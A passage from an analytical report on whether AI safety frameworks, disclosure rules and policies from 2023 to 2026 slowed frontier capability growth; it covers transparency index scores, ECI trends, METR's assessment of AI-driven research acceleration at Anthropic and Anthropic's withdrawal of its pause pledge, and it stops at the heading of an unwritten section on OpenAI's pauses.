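Google DeepMind also updated its framework in February and September 2025. It designed its tests to give a warning before a model reached a critical capability level. Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the warning for cyberattacks, and the company responded with plans to test more often and speed up work on safeguards. In August, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that spends longer on hard problems, set off the warning for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

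The company added safeguards to Deep Think as a precaution and released it to paying subscribers. It reported no delay to either model and no stop in training. It responded to a warning more mildly than Anthropic did because the warning meant only that a later model might soon reach the critical level, while Anthropic was unsure whether Opus 4 already had.

The September version had more potential to affect development because Google DeepMind now planned to review the safety of large-scale internal use, as well as public release, once a model reached its critical levels for AI research. Such a review could keep the company from using a model to speed up its own work, which few other measures of the period could do. But the company had not reported any model at those levels by the end of 2025, so the rule had not yet applied.

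## What developers disclosed from 2023 to 2025

By the end of 2025, several leading developers were telling the public more about the dangers of their models than in early 2023, and less about how they had built them. OpenAI was already doing both when it released GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the model's scores on dozens of exams and comes with a long system card on its risks. But OpenAI published nothing about the model's size, hardware, training compute, data or training method, citing "the competitive landscape" and safety. Even the graphs showing how well OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's performance from smaller models give no absolute compute figures, only each model's compute as a fraction of GPT-4's.

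OpenAI may have been sincere in citing safety, since publishing the full technical details would have helped careless developers as well as careful ones. But a company that wanted only to protect its lead would have withheld the same facts. No government had required the GPT-4 system card, and OpenAI published it four months before the White House commitments, so policy does not fully explain the system cards that followed.

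### Three rounds of the transparency index

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), led by researchers at Stanford University, is the main attempt to measure what developers disclose. It introduced 100 yes-or-no indicators in October 2023. About a third cover what goes into a model (data, labour and compute), another third cover the model itself, including its abilities and risks, and the rest cover its distribution and use. A company earns a point for each item it discloses in enough detail. Two researchers score every item separately, and the company can contest the result.

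The average score was 37 out of 100 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 41 in December 2025. The scoring method changed each time, so the rise and fall may not reflect changes in how open developers were.

For the first edition, the researchers searched for public information themselves. For the second, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) kept the same 100 indicators but asked companies to submit reports, which could include unpublished information. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, so much of the 21-point rise in the average score came from asking them for it. Five of the 19 developers the researchers contacted did not submit a report, so the average excludes some that may have been more secretive.

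The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), was harder to score well on. It kept only nine indicators unchanged, reworked 36 and added 55. For example, a company could no longer earn a point by saying that its model was capable of "text generation" and instead had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. The index also added companies such as xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Only seven of the 13 companies filed their own reports. Researchers wrote the reports for the other six, which scored about half as much on average.

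Six companies appear in all three editions, which at least removes the effect of changing the companies:

| Company | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average | 36 | 54 | 43 |

Wan and colleagues give two different 2025 scores for Anthropic and two for Meta. The table uses the higher score for each company, which is consistent with the overall average. All six companies' scores fell after 2024. The stricter indicators could easily explain small drops such as Amazon's, but are a less likely explanation for Meta's and OpenAI's.

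Some companies also stopped disclosing information they had shared before, which is better evidence of a retreat than the totals. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name one in 2025. Meta had reported using 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips for its earlier model, but for Llama 4 it gave only the type of chip and the total chip-hours. Meta also published no technical report for Llama 4, less than a year after describing Llama 3 in unusual detail. AI21 Labs stopped reporting its training compute.

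Only IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, disclosed their training compute in 2025, although it is the figure that matters most for judging the pace of development. Google said such numbers could help competitors and attackers work out its methods. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three of the 34 points available for information about data, compute and other inputs. Outsiders therefore have to estimate the size of frontier training runs, even though that size determines which models several laws cover.

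Companies were more open about test results, especially those on capabilities. Twelve of the 13 published tests of their models' capabilities, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at release.

### Twelve frameworks and their grades

The number of published safety frameworks rose much more clearly. Only Anthropic had one in September 2023, three companies had one by the end of May 2024, and METR counted twelve companies with one in December 2025. Ten of the twelve had signed the Seoul commitments at the summit, and the other two are Nvidia and Magic, a start-up that develops coding models.

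The documents differ so much that their number alone means little. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve. Eleven describe how the company protects model weights, but only seven say the company will try to bring out a model's full abilities during tests. A company that doesn't do this can wrongly conclude that a model is below a threshold. Cohere's framework mainly covers harms such as malware and discrimination, so it gives little guidance on when catastrophic risk should stop a training run.

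In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded all twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company finds risks, how it measures them, what it does about them, and who makes and checks the decisions. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best part of every rival's framework would have scored 54%, which suggests that much of the median company's shortfall came from omitting practices that at least one competitor had already put in writing.

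Companies most often fell short on basic practices. Most scored near zero on looking for dangers that nobody had listed in advance, and all scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. They tended to address the risk of losing control of a model by describing research they hoped to do rather than safeguards. Seven companies scored zero on internal audits. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps, including pausing development, and did not make clear who could veto a decision.

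The standard is strict, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their practices. The grades also cover only what companies wrote, and a company could be more or less careful than its framework suggests. But outsiders have little else to go on when judging whether a company would stop training. California's SB 53 may even encourage vagueness, because a company that can be fined for breaking its own framework has a reason to promise less.

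### Late model cards and delayed papers

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 but did not publish a model card, a short document on a model's tests and limits, until 16 April. Google said it had waited because the release was experimental. xAI took longer with Grok 4, which it launched on 9 July, and published the model card on 20 August.

Google had promised the White House to report publicly on its models. In Wang and colleagues' breakdown, that promise covers safety evaluations and the adversarial tests used to decide whether a model is fit for release. xAI never made the White House commitments, but it had agreed in Seoul to be open about how it carried out its safety commitments. Neither pledge set a deadline for reporting on a new model, so both companies could argue that publishing a model card late still met their pledge. Even so, the public could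 use both models for weeks before seeing the safety information the pledges were meant to provide.

A reporting duty can delay a release only if the company waits until the report is ready. In these cases, Google and xAI released their models before the reports were ready.

Google DeepMind also began to hold back research. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing current and former researchers, that the company had made its review of papers stricter and imposed a six-month wait on "strategic" papers about generative AI. No government had asked for the change, which was meant to protect the company's competitive position. Such secrecy could have slowed the field more than many of the safety measures did. The transformer, the design behind GPT-4 and most other large language models, came from a paper that Google researchers published in 2017. A six-month wait on an idea that important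 would hold back every rival that needed it, though Google could keep using it. Nobody has measured the effect of the 2025 rule, and ideas also spread when researchers change jobs.

### Policy, customers and rivals

The later safety frameworks are the easiest public disclosures to trace to a policy. Seven of the ten Seoul signatories on METR's list had no published framework when the Seoul summit opened, and all seven produced at least a draft by the Paris deadline. They might eventually have written frameworks anyway, but probably not all in that period.

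The EU's effect on public disclosure was still small in 2025. Companies that signed its code of practice scored 11.2 points higher on the transparency index than those that did not, but the difference falls to about four points without IBM, a signatory that scored 95. The code appeared halfway through the scoring, and Wan and colleagues do not think it affected the results. They did notice that Google had added harmful manipulation, a risk listed in the code, to its safety framework. One of the researchers, Rishi Bommasani, also helped write the code, which might have made him more likely to see its influence, but he and his colleagues reported little. The EU's requirement to publish summaries of training data should have a clearer effect on later editions of the index.

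The index probably prompted some disclosures. Wang and colleagues had found no public evidence from 11 of 16 companies that they were protecting model weights as promised, while the 2025 index found such evidence from eight of 13. The two studies cover different companies, but Wan and colleagues say that some of the eight disclosed their measures because they were asked to for the index.

Customers and competitors explain much of the remaining difference in what companies disclose. The three highest scorers in 2025, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses. These customers want to know what is in a model because they take on legal and practical risks when they build products on it. Companies gain from publishing good test scores, which help sell any model, but describing their training data may help both their competitors and the copyright holders who are suing them.

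OpenAI began publishing system cards for its own reasons, and safety frameworks then gave companies specific thresholds to report against. Anthropic's detailed account of why it could not rule out weapons risks from Claude Opus 4 would make little sense without the policy that set the threshold. However, Anthropic wrote that policy voluntarily, before any government required one.

### Models in use before release

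None of these disclosures reliably shows what a company can do before it releases a model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that the public learns about a model's abilities at its release or shortly afterwards, and that it is unclear whether companies test models as thoroughly before using them internally as they do before release.

Companies have said a little about using their models internally before release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that its Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". OpenAI has said that its researchers used its coding system, Codex, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex versions. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025, since updated) adds Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 to the models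 that companies appear to have used before release. Except for some versions of Codex, all of these models date from 2026, so these examples show that the practice exists but not how common it was earlier.

Companies may keep more models to themselves as models get better at research. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that, of 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected a public release. One participant thought companies would train a large model, keep it, and sell cheaper models distilled from it. These are predictions from a small group, but companies have a clear incentive to keep such a model.

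The length of the gap is known for only a few models. It was about seven months for GPT-4, almost four for o3 (counting from the first results OpenAI showed) and at most about 12 weeks for Claude Opus 4. ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead, but this is a guess about the difference between American and Chinese companies, not about the whole gap. A range of two to seven months fits these cases, though no developer has published the dates needed to tell whether the gap grew or shrank over the period.

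A constant gap would not distort the measured speed of progress, but a changing one would. If two models finish training some months apart and come out some months apart, then

measured growth = true growth × (months between finishing dates ÷ months between release dates)

Suppose true growth is 14 ECI points a year, and a company releases two models a year apart, the first two months after finishing its training and the second five months after. The second model finished training 9 months after the first (12 + 2 − 5), so it scores 10.5 points higher. A chart based on release dates would show growth of 10.5 points a year, a quarter below the true rate.

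From 2023 to 2025 the charts probably had the opposite error and overstated the speed of progress. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4. If OpenAI held GPT-5 for only two months before release, about 34 months of development separated the two models, and the charts overstate the speed of progress by about 17%. That error could hide a real slowdown of up to 15%.

Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report internal models' scores on selected benchmarks with every major update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. Outsiders could then date a new ability to within about three months, even if the company never released the model. They also suggest reporting how much computing power goes to internal models, but warn that a rival who saw a large shift towards internal use might speed up in response, so they prefer that companies share such figures confidentially with regulators or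 other trusted outsiders. California and the EU already require some reporting on internal use, but neither specifies which facts a company must include.

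## Whether capability growth slowed after the measures

The best released models improved much faster from 2024 onwards than in 2023, although most of the measures came into force during or after 2023. Dating models by release distorts the measured speed of progress somewhat, but not enough to reverse this finding. Only the eleven months after GPT-4's release look like a slowdown, and other causes explain it better than policy does. The faster growth does not prove that the measures had no effect, because growth might have been faster still without them.

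### The frontier from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

The table below lists the main record-setting models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The scores are from Epoch AI's September 2026 data, except the last, which is from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 |
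| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 |

The frontier rose by 0.3 points in the first year after GPT-4's release, 16.2 points in the second, and 15.9 points in the third.

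Epoch AI tested whether the pace of capability growth changed, using 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 of which set a record. Its researchers fitted two straight lines joined at each of 5,000 possible dates, and the error was smallest for 8 April 2024. The frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it.

The evidence that growth sped up is fairly strong. The 90% intervals for the growth rate are 6 to 11 points a year before the bend and 13 to 18 after it, and two lines scored better than one in 80 to 90% of resampled datasets, depending on how heavily the test penalised the extra line. The date of the bend is much less certain, with an interval from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024. That period includes the pause letter, the White House commitments, the first safety frameworks and Biden's executive order, so the bend cannot be matched to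 any one event.

In a later analysis, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. The reasoning frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. The reasoning line is fitted to models up to June 2026. Extended to early September, it gives a score of 165.3, within a point of GPT-6 Astra's.

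Reasoning models probably don't explain the whole speed-up. The trend line fits best when the speed-up starts five months before the first reasoning model, and the best non-reasoning score rose by 11 points between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and GPT-4.5 a year later. Non-reasoning models gained an average of 6 points a year, but that average combines a flat year with a year of fast growth.

### Eight curves and four measures

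In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight curves by how well they predicted the capabilities of later models. Three of them were a straight line, a line with a possible bend, and separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The other five could only get steeper over time. The most extreme was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date.

The researchers applied the curves to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. They judged each curve mainly by its prediction errors over the following six months. They also checked whether dropping a single model would change which curve performed best, and repeated the analysis with scores interpolated between releases, because more frequent releases can look like faster progress.

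Progress accelerated on the first three measures. Across these, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models fit the data best. In that fit, reasoning models made a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Several of the steepening curves fit individual measures nearly as well, so the test does not establish whether growth is still accelerating or has settled at a higher rate.

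Scores on WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. The benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their recent training on such conditions. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, which makes a change in the trend hard to detect.

The test provides useful evidence about 2025 but little about the first measures. Its earliest predictions for the ECI start from June 2024, after the flat period had ended, so it could have missed a slowdown in 2023 that was followed by a recovery.

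### How fast time horizons doubled

METR's time horizons show a similar change of pace. On METR's original tasks, as compiled by Epoch AI, GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) 18.7 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) 289 minutes. The doubling time between two models is

doubling time = days between releases ÷ log₂(later horizon ÷ earlier horizon)

This gives doubling times of 464 ÷ 1.8 ≈ 258 days for the first interval and 522 ÷ 3.95 ≈ 132 days for the second. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, used a revised set of tasks and estimated a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Epoch AI found that growth in the original series sped up by about 40% in October 2024.

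These figures are rough. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon runs from 109 minutes to more than 20 hours, because few of METR's tasks are long enough to test such a model properly. The second doubling time above would be 205 days at the lower bound and 86 days at the upper bound. In March 2026 METR also corrected a modelling assumption, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling.

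By the spring of 2026, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the time horizon cannot show whether growth slowed later in 2026.

### The flat year after GPT-4

The top scores in the ECI table are some evidence that the first measures slowed AI development. The frontier rose from 126.2 to 126.5 in eleven and a half months, whereas growth of 8 points a year would have added nearly 8. Time horizons also barely moved. Claude 3 Opus's was 6.4 minutes, only a minute longer than GPT-4's, and that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo was 8.6 minutes, with an interval from 4 to 16. The plateau was probably real, because it appears in two metrics built from largely different tests.

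The plateau began with GPT-4's release, eight days before the pause letter and months before the first White House commitments or safety framework. Policy is therefore a poor explanation for its start, though the measures could have prolonged it.

If the measures had held back the whole field, the developers behind OpenAI should have slowed down too. In May 2023 the best model from any of them was Google's PaLM 2-L, at 114.7. By February 2024 it was Claude 3 Opus, at 126.5:

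126.5 − 114.7 = 11.8 points in nine and a half months

That is about 15 points a year, as fast as the frontier grew after 2024. The starting point is uncertain, since PaLM 2-L's 90% interval runs from 106 to 127. Starting instead from Anthropic's Claude 2 in July 2023, which has a narrower interval, the gain is 7 points in under eight months, or 11 a year. Anthropic made that gain in the same months that it promised to pause at danger thresholds.

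The ECI frontier tracks only the highest score so far, so it doesn't show gains by developers behind the leader. GPT-4 was so far ahead that OpenAI's rivals could improve quickly for almost a year without raising the frontier. OpenAI didn't raise it in that time either. Its main new model, GPT-4 Turbo, scores 126.0, about the same as GPT-4, but cost customers much less, so the company was evidently working on price as well as capability.

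A chip shortage is another likely cause. Training a model with ten times GPT-4's compute in three months would have taken about 67,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed, or more than 200,000 of the older A100s. In 2023 Nvidia had more orders for H100s than it could fill, and a developer that got the chips still had to build a data centre with enough power and cooling. xAI trained Grok 3 on a cluster of around 100,000 H100s, but not until 2024.

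Chips can be only part of the explanation, though. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.5 Sonnet took only about 1.3 times as much training compute as GPT-4, yet it scores almost four points higher. A developer with GPT-4's chips could therefore have beaten GPT-4 with better methods. Finding those methods also takes time, and rivals could not copy OpenAI's because the company had published few details of its model.

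One comparison is less favourable to this account. With older models included, Epoch AI scores GPT-3.5 at 118.6 in March 2022 and GPT-4 at 125.8 a year later. A line through those two scores would have reached about 136.6 by September 2024. The first reasoning models scored almost exactly that, but the best non-reasoning model of that month, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, was still four points short. Something may therefore have delayed non-reasoning models by about half a year. But the line is based on two models, and the uncertainty interval for GPT-3.5's score is 18 points wide, which is enough to eliminate the shortfall or double it.

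### How large a delay would be visible

The pause letter asked for six months. If every developer had complied fully, and had made no progress in the meantime, the cost at the growth rates of the time would have been

6 points a year × 0.5 years = 3 points

8 points a year × 0.5 years = 4 points

The 90% interval for GPT-4 alone runs from 120.8 to 130.1, a width of 9.3 points, which is more than twice the size of the effect.

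The gap between two models is what matters here. Claude 3 Opus has an interval from 122.1 to 128.9. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the margin on the difference would be roughly

√(4.6² + 3.4²) ≈ 5.7 points

The frontier's change over the flat period would then be 0.3 ± 5.7 points, a range from a fall of 5.4 to a rise of 6.0. Normal growth of 6 points a year would just fit inside that range, so even in the flat year, growth may have slowed less than it appears.

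However, the errors in the two scores are correlated because the models took many of the same tests. If the index overstates the difficulty of a shared test, both scores come out too high and the difference between them hardly changes. With an assumed correlation of 0.8, the margin shrinks from 5.7 points to about 2.8. Growth of 6 points would then fall well outside the range, but the effect of a six-month delay would still be about as large as the margin.

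Epoch AI has since changed its method. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a version that allows direct comparisons between models and has better-justified uncertainty estimates. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) points out a weakness in how the new version handles perfect scores.

Delays became easier to see as growth sped up and the scores got more precise. For each date, Epoch AI gives a range in which the next record-setting model should fall 90% of the time:

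| | March 2024, non-reasoning | August 2025, reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 129.2 | 150.1 |
| Bottom of the range | 123.6 | 147.4 |
| Gap | 5.6 points | 2.7 points |
| Growth per year | 6.4 points | 14.2 points |
| Delay needed to fall below the range | More than 10 months | About 10 weeks |

A sudden delay affecting all the leading developers would therefore have had to last most of a year to stand out in early 2024, but only about ten weeks by the summer of 2025. The delays with known dates were shorter than that. For example, OpenAI postponed gpt-oss, which was not a frontier model, by about three weeks.

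A gradual slowdown is harder to detect than a sudden delay. If safety work had cut the growth rate by 5% from the start, the frontier would have risen by 13.3 points a year instead of 14, and after two years it would have been 1.4 points lower. The fitted line would have been slightly less steep, with no break.

### Around Biden's order and its repeal

When Biden signed the executive order requiring AI developers to report on their largest models, on 30 October 2023, the capability frontier had already been flat for seven and a half months. Over the next ten and a half months it rose by 10.5 points, with o1-mini setting the new high. The change in trend nearest to the order was upward, the opposite of what we would expect if the order had slowed development.

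This is weak evidence about the order itself. No model set a record between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, so the data cannot distinguish a change in October 2023 from one in July or December. Developers had also planned, and in some cases started, training the models of early 2024 before Biden signed the order.

The effect of the January 2025 repeal is easier to check because the repeal falls in the middle of a well-measured period. If the order had slowed developers, growth should have picked up once they had time to respond to its repeal. OpenAI released o1 five weeks before the repeal, and the frontier rose by 12.4 points from o1 to GPT-5.2 Pro a year later, slightly below the trend of 14 points a year. A single straight line fits the reasoning models released before and after the repeal.

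Growth might have picked up only after a year or more, when new data centres opened. The frontier rose 15 points a year from December 2025 to June 2026, but the difference between 12.4 and 15 is well within the noise. The order had required only reports, so there was also little reason to expect a break in the trend.

### Faster growth without a comparison

The measures may have slowed capability growth even though it accelerated. Suppose that reasoning models and higher spending would have raised growth from 8 to 18 points a year, and the measures reduced it by 2.5 points. The frontier would then have risen by 15.5 points a year, as it did after April 2024. It would also have risen at that rate if the measures had no effect and the new methods added less, so the trend alone is not enough to tell which happened.

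The timing also makes it hard to separate any effect of the policy measures from the effects of much larger technical changes. Epoch AI notes that several related changes arrived within a few months of each other. Companies released reasoning models, used more reinforcement learning (training in which a model tries many solutions and learns from those that succeed), and let models use more computing power on each answer. The first joint government tests, the US testing agreements and the Seoul commitments also date from 2024.

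Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, so gains in those two areas could hide a slowdown in other abilities. Even frontier models rank differently from one skill to another. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra leads in mathematics with 170 points but trails Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, with 164 points to Fable's 167.

What companies did is better evidence that the effect was small. To reduce frontier progress by 2.5 points a year, the measures would have had to make leading developers stop training, lose a good share of their chips or move many researchers to other work. No developer reported stopping training before 2026, the laws set no limits on training compute, and the American companies at the frontier gained chips from the export controls.

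### Compute and money

If policy had been holding developers back, the effect might have shown up first in training compute. Growth in training compute did slow for OpenAI's flagship models. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train, GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ and GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10²⁵. That is growth of about 4.5-fold a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but only about 1.6-fold a year from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

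Compute thresholds are unlikely to explain GPT-5's level of training compute. GPT-5 was below 10²⁶ FLOP by this estimate, but Trump had ended the American reporting duty at that level six months before OpenAI released the model, and California's SB 53 was not yet law. GPT-5 was also far above the EU's threshold. The estimate ranges from 2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the model may not have been below 10²⁶.

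Other developers kept increasing training compute. xAI's Grok 4, released a month before GPT-5, was trained with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 24 times as much as GPT-4, which amounts to growth of nearly fourfold a year. Yet Grok 4 scores 146.9 on the ECI, three points below GPT-5, which probably used less than a seventh as much compute. By 2025, developers could gain more from better methods than from larger training runs. A law based only on training operations would therefore have missed much of the acceleration.

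Epoch AI estimated the compute of several models, including GPT-4o, from their benchmark scores, so those estimates cannot be used as independent evidence of how compute relates to capability.

Spending rose throughout the period. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025. Much of that pays for data centres that serve customers, and some is unrelated to AI, so the total does not measure spending on frontier training. But the increase does not suggest that investors expected rules to hold the industry back.

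### METR's look inside Anthropic

Public scores leave out unreleased models. Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, with access to internal data that outsiders rarely see. It published the result on 5 November 2026 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the researchers had benchmark scores for unreleased models, training-compute figures, records of how efficient Anthropic's methods had become, and staff surveys. They also interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

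Their main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores on it have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. It attributed most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research, but thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI use accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

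Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough check. Between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic's best score rose by 12.9 points a year. From then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 it rose by 22.4 points a year:

22.4 ÷ 12.9 ≈ 1.7

This ratio is close to METR's figure, but it depends on where the period ends. Anthropic did not beat Fable 5's score in the next six weeks, and including those weeks lowers the ratio to about 1.5.

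The frontier as a whole did not double its pace in the same period, partly because Anthropic was catching up. Sonnet 4.5 was about three points behind GPT-5 when it came out. Lorica reports that METR's estimate falls to 1.4 times when models from other developers are included, and that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three more Anthropic models whose training finished between July and October 2026. Epoch AI's public scores leave them out because Anthropic had not released them.

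Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains. In informal polls, users of its best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. If both figures are right, most of that extra work is not turning into better models, perhaps because experiments still have to wait for chips. The staff estimates may also be unreliable, because people are poor judges of how long a task would have taken them without help.

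In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani list METR's reasons for caution. The acceleration may apply only to tasks a computer can grade, or Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent gains look larger. METR's researchers also disagreed among themselves about parts of the assessment.

Outsiders cannot check much of it. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that this made the work harder to verify. He said the company wanted to protect commercial secrets and avoid giving other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. METR takes no payment for such work,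 but NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that companies have given it model access and free usage.

The assessment compares Anthropic with its own past, so it cannot show how fast the company would have moved without its safety framework or California's law. It does show that neither kept development from speeding up at Anthropic, whose framework outside graders had scored highest. METR also reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

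## The pause pledge withdrawn and training actually paused, 2026

Anthropic removed the promise to pause from its safety framework on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, so the promise was gone when METR examined the company that autumn. It had never stopped a training run. Later that year, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped or postponed some of their training anyway.

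### Why Anthropic withdrew the pledge

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. It argued that the danger from AI depends on what every developer does, so no developer can remove it alone. If a careful company paused while others carried on, Anthropic said, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

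The thresholds had also proved harder to apply than Anthropic expected. As with Claude Opus 4, its biology tests could not establish whether the risk was low or high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because better models were available by the time it finished. Anthropic thought these ambiguous results made a weak case for asking rivals and governments to act when the US government was more interested in growth and competition. It also doubted that one company could build the safeguards that later thresholds would require. RAND had judged its highest grade of security for model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the later safeguards to be easy to meet, but said this would have defeated the policy's purpose.

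Version 3.0 instead has two lists, one of what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do. Strong protection against theft by states is now only on the industry list. As Williams and Freund explain, the old policy started from strict safeguards and let Anthropic relax them if rivals did not match them. The new one starts from weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if rivals do so or if it has a clear lead.

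Anthropic also promised to publish a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a Risk Report that has to explain why it thinks the benefits of continuing justify the risks. The reports also cover unreleased models that pose significant extra risk, including any that do large-scale research entirely by themselves. This is more than Anthropic previously had to disclose about internal models, but the policy requires outside review only for very capable models and heavily redacted reports.

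An appendix still contains two narrow commitments to delay development. Both cover models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. First, if Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no rival is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, it will delay if every rival with such a model has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are weaker. Neither commitment applies if even one careless rival is close behind.

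### What the unused promise was worth

Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, were at first rather negative about the change. They thought it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because doing so would no longer break a public pledge and draw scrutiny. They also thought an actual pause would have been a credible warning to governments, and that a Risk Report admitting high risk while defending a release was unlikely to cause the same alarm. They worried that other companies would copy the weaker promises without the new reports, and thought Anthropic's own argument obliged it to push harder for regulation.

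Williams and Freund's view of the policy improved as they studied it. If Anthropic had kept the pledge and then used its exception for careless rivals, it would have had an incentive to argue that its own models added little danger. They preferred an honest statement of what the company would do, and had already thought a pause unlikely.

Other critics had taken the pledge more literally. One wrote, in a comment on Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that he should hold it to account. The blogger Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments. Zvi asked why any other company should make a promise that Anthropic could not.

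The pledge was fairly easy to keep while the required safeguards were within reach, and Anthropic withdrew it before reaching the levels at which it might have had to stop for years. The record from 2023 to 2026 therefore shows what Anthropic would do when keeping the pledge required moderate sacrifices. Anyone who had counted on the company to stop when that required a much greater sacrifice had overestimated the pledge. The pledge still had some value. It helped produce the safeguards on Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic would have had little reason to accept so much criticism for withdrawing it if it hadn't constrained the company.

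The withdrawal also does not help measure how much the pledge slowed development. Anthropic had no paused training run to restart in February, so faster progress afterwards cannot be attributed to the withdrawal.

### OpenAI's pauses

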